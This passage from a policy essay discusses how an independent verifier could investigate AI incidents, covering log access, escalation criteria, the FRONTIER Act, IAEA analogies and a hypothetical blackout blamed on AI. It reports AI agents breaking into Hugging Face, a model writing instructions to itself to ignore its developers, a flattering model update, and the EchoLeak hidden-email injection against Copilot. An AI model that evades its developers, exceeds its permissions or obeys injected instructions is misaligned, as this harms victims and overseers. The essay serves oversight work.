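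Hugging Face had such records. It announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and its statement that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July matched the transcripts. The German wiki had a public edit history. Other incidents leave no trace outside the company. One of the six that OpenAI disclosed in September involved an unreleased model that, in 27 summaries of its own work, wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers. Everything the public knows about those summaries comes from OpenAI.

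## What a verifier of AI emergencies would need

A standing verifier of AI incidents would need rights of access that no company could renegotiate after each incident, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. It would have to establish whether an alleged event happened, whether an AI system was involved and which one, whether the system was acting on someone's instructions, and whether the danger is continuing. No existing body can demand answers to these questions across borders, but researchers, legislators and companies have proposed parts of such a body.

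### How AI evidence differs

Private companies hold most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they rarely include an agent's instructions, reasoning or actions. Companies may not keep these records for long. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' exchanges with its models for 30 days by default, about as long as sarin remains detectable in a survivor's blood. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage altogether.

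AI models also change, so investigators need the exact version that was running, with the same settings and surrounding software. Otherwise they may test a different system. Even the developer may not know what a change has done. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made one of its models excessively flattering, and the company could only suggest that several changes had combined to cause it.

A government can also make the claim. It might blame AI for a disaster in order to detain critics at home or retaliate against a rival's AI company. The government would control the damaged site, while a foreign company might hold the logs that could disprove the claim.

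### When to investigate

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. The criteria first rule out incidents that AI did not help to cause and those that existing rules exclude, such as military ones. Three kinds of event then qualify immediately, even if no one has been harmed yet: help with making weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define it), and a developer's loss of control. The remaining criteria are for grouping incidents with a common cause, grading the harm, determining whether it crosses borders or is irreversible, and identifying near misses.

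The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, including an espionage campaign by state-sponsored hackers who used AI. Two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. The criteria excluded one of those three, the use of AI in military targeting, because it was military, so a government might avoid scrutiny by calling an incident military.

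Current laws often require a report only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53 makes theft of model weights reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, though a developer may never learn what the thieves did with them. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would drop that condition. It would give developers 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had occurred. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

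The criteria are weak for disputed claims because their first test is whether AI was a cause, which may be the very point governments disagree about. The framework allows for degrees of confidence, so a verifier could require only low confidence at that stage. The verifier would also need a trigger missing from both the criteria and the bill, namely a government's use of an alleged AI attack to justify emergency powers.

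### Access to records

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete activity logs by default, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers, and keep them longer if an investigation begins. Published incident reports would contain only redacted extracts from the logs, but investigators could ask for the rest. After a severe incident, investigators could re-run the model under the original conditions.

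METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. At OpenAI it got only part of this access, and such limits are common. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term.

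The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization's staff could see unredacted records and question employees, and would have to describe any material limits on their access in their report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, objects that the bill invites confidential reports from the public without protecting employees who make them from being fired.

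Investigators also need records that the developer does not control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways for governments to check on one another's large AI projects:

- security features built into AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
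- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could begin fairly soon, while much of the hardware still has to be built or tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that in the meantime inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. These methods suit projects that use thousands of chips for months. They would help show whether a company had accounted for all its computing, but could easily miss a small group running one dangerous agent.

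### Who was giving the instructions?

Given the fight over blame in Syria, it would be sensible for an AI verifier to have authority from the start to identify who or what was behind an incident, before anyone knows whom its findings will embarrass. It could name the AI system and the account directing it, and leave legal responsibility to courts and governments.

Finding the account would not always show who controlled the agent. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. An agent hijacked this way follows instructions from someone other than its user. Its written reasoning might reveal the hijacking, but such reasoning does not always reflect what caused the agent's behaviour.

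Aviation investigators avoid assigning blame so that people will speak freely, and international aviation rules extend this principle to near misses. This approach works well for preventing accidents but would be less satisfactory for a government that says it is under attack.

### Staff, money and secrecy

Fortune (2026) points out that most experts in advanced AI safety work for the companies that build it. The FRONTIER Act could help create a separate profession of verifiers. Licensed organisations would have to show that they were independent of the industry. If regulators applied that rule to every former employee, they would exclude many of the people best able to read the logs. It would be more practical to bar people from cases involving a recent employer and publish their remaining interests.

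The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already faced questions about conflicts of interest. In September 2026 it published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which assessed the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel had criticised OpenAI in the brief, writing that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. This is some evidence against a bias in the company's favour, but it won't reassure a reader who suspects the panel of exaggerating the danger.

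Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire and pay their own verifiers. The bill also requires separate annual audits and forbids payments to auditors that depend on the result, but any auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. It charges large developers fees to cover the cost of a public register. A similar levy, collected in advance, could pay for investigations without letting the company under investigation choose the investigators. It could also provide a reserve against late payments like those now disrupting the OPCW.

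Secrecy is partly a technical problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the research institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini model with questions hidden from Google, while Google kept its own secrets from the testers. The testers still had to trust Google for part of the process. Investigating an incident this way would be harder because someone has to read the logs.

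The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact what they publish but require them to justify each redaction, keep the original for at least five years and give the government a full copy. Verifiers would send their assessments to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit them first. The bill's reports to Congress on incidents would contain only anonymised totals, which the public could not use to judge a single alleged attack. Government reviews can also be secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the confidential framework under which federal officials review advanced AI.

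### What transfers from nuclear inspection

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and examined three in detail. Krawec takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency.

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High; nobody's consent needed |
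| Voluntary reports on trade and research | Companies disclose incidents, computing use and test results | Medium; depends on companies' goodwill |
| Compulsory list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low; needs an authority that can demand it |

The easiest tool to copy may not be the most useful in an emergency. A public database might have captured the posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, but not events recorded only in a company's files. A hardware list could reveal machines missing from a company's logs, though it would not show what an agent did.

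The IAEA's practice of comparing sources may be more useful than any single tool. The agency checks a state's declarations against its own inspectors' measurements and outside information. An investigator of an AI emergency could likewise compare the developer's logs with the victim's logs and public traces.

### Where to put it

In May 2026 OpenAI supported creating a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy. The article does not list inspections among its functions. American leadership would also be awkward in a dispute over an American company's model.

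National AI institutes already have technical staff and work together in a network. The network's members have agreed that evaluation reports should let others repeat the results, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But their joint work is about testing models, and a national institute would struggle to look neutral if its own government had made the accusation.

Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs at the world’s top AI* that more than 100 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter in September asking for independent evaluators inside every leading AI company. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing groups, organised the letter. The evaluators would review incidents as well as training and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit some evaluators. David Duvenaud, a signatory who used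 to lead an evaluation team at Anthropic, said evaluators must have deep access and protection from retaliation.

| Route | Main advantage | Weakness in a disputed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| New international agency | Could have its own inspectors and treaty rights | Would probably take years to negotiate |
| Network of national institutes | Staff and working relationships already exist | Members answer to governments that may be parties to the dispute |
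| Evaluators inside companies | Can secure logs within hours | Cannot see the victim's systems, or models run elsewhere |
| Accident board on the aviation model | Staff learn from near misses, not only disasters | The country where the accident happened normally leads |
| UN body | Broadest membership | Consensus or a veto could block it |

The UN route looked difficult when the Security Council discussed the risks of advanced AI on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid and accurate incident reports, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for ways to let states assess advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council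 hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio also wanted governments to license advanced AI systems.

Governments were more divided. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that talks must proceed by consensus. Both positions leave little room for compulsory inspections, but a state could still invite investigators.

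The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A compact could be quicker to agree than a treaty, but independent checks will achieve little unless its members specify who may demand a check and what records investigators will get.

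The least ambitious workable arrangement might combine two of these routes. Evaluators inside companies would preserve the logs, and an international roster of experts, like the one the Secretary-General's Mechanism draws on, would investigate when a state asked. This would need fewer permanent staff than a new agency, but it would still depend on consent wherever no law required access.

### Would it work?

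Miles Brundage supports the idea of an "IAEA for AI" but has also made some of the best arguments against relying on it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet the bombing went ahead. He expects a "last mile" problem in AI too. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, or fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The 2015 Iran deal aimed to provide about a year's warning of a bomb, whereas a dangerous change to an AI system might take minutes.

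The short warning time is a serious objection to a body meant to prevent violations, but it matters less for one that investigates incidents afterwards, provided the logs survive. Brundage's point about Iran applies to both kinds of body, because no verifier can stop a government that has already decided to act.

Brundage hopes AI auditors will help complete the last part of verification, but METR and Redwood's experience suggests that people will still have to check the auditors' work.

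Others doubt that Washington and Beijing should negotiate over verification at all. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the planned dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without an arms-control deal. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Beijing, likewise argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. A common format for logs and an emergency contact in each country would fit within such a dialogue and make a later investigation much easier.

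Verification can also be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A government might invent an attack to obtain a foreign company's records. Investigators could reduce that risk by requesting only records of activity linked to the time and target of the alleged attack, and by reading them on the company's premises instead of handing them to the accuser.

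### A blackout blamed on AI

Suppose the power fails across a country one evening. By morning, its government says that a rogue AI from a rival state attacked the grid. The government suspends parliament, blocks foreign websites and detains several engineers. The cause might be a broken transformer, human hackers, hackers using AI, an AI agent that exceeded its instructions, or officials who staged the outage.

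In the first 24 hours, a verifier with experts on call would mainly preserve evidence. It would ask the grid operator, AI companies and cloud providers to freeze their records and send hashes of them, so that later alterations would show. It could easily confirm the blackout from satellite images of dark cities and from measurements of the disturbance in neighbouring countries on the same grid. It could not yet tell whether AI was involved. Even an honest company's denial would be weak evidence this early, since OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

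Within 72 hours, investigators could compare the grid operator's records with AI companies' logs. If false commands had opened circuit breakers, and a company's logs showed an agent sending the same commands at the same moments, the case for AI involvement would be strong. Commands arriving several times a second would not be enough to show AI involvement, because ordinary software can send them that fast too. If the attackers had run a downloadable model on their own machines, no AI company would have logs, and investigators would have to rely on traces left in the grid's computers.

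In 30 days, inspectors could read the agent's instructions, interview staff and re-run the same model on a copy of the control system. They might find that a saboteur had given the agent its orders, that hidden text in a maintenance file had hijacked it, or that the operator had asked it to balance the electricity supply and it had exceeded its permissions. Only in the third case would the agent be "rogue" in the government's sense.

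| Question | 24 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Blackout confirmed, cause unknown | Fault or false commands, if the operator shares its logs | Full sequence of events |
| Was AI involved? | Unknown | Provisional answer, if logs match | Firm answer in many cases; perhaps none if the attackers ran their own model |
| Which system? | Unknown | Probable model and account, if a company hosted it | Exact version |
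| Was it acting on instructions? | Unknown | Perhaps, if the instructions survive | Probably clear; why training produced the behaviour may take months |
| Is the danger continuing? | Assume so, and isolate critical controls | Whether the known route into the grid is closed | Whether the intruder left other ways in |

These answers would also help show whether the emergency powers were justified. If the cause was a technician's error that engineers had fixed by the third day, the government would have no case for keeping parliament closed. A real attack might justify disconnecting parts of the grid, but not detaining critics who had nothing to do with it.

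The government might refuse access, saying that the grid's layout is secret or that the attack is still under way. Investigators could offer managed access, as chemical inspectors do, and limit their request to a few hours of logs. If the government still refused, the investigators should publish their request and report the claim as unverified. Refusal would not prove that officials had staged the blackout, but it would be more suspicious here than in Iraq or Iran, because this government would be withholding evidence for its own accusation.

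If the AI company refused instead, investigators could turn to the grid's logs, cloud providers and whistleblowers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large American developer that withheld records from its licensed verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day. A foreign verifier would have no such power without help from the company's own government, which in this case would be the accused rival.

The same bill limits the government's emergency powers over AI companies in ways other countries could adapt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. The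 bill does not require an outside verifier to confirm the danger. A law on emergency powers could add that requirement, so that measures based on an alleged AI attack would lapse after 30 days unless investigators had seen the evidence.
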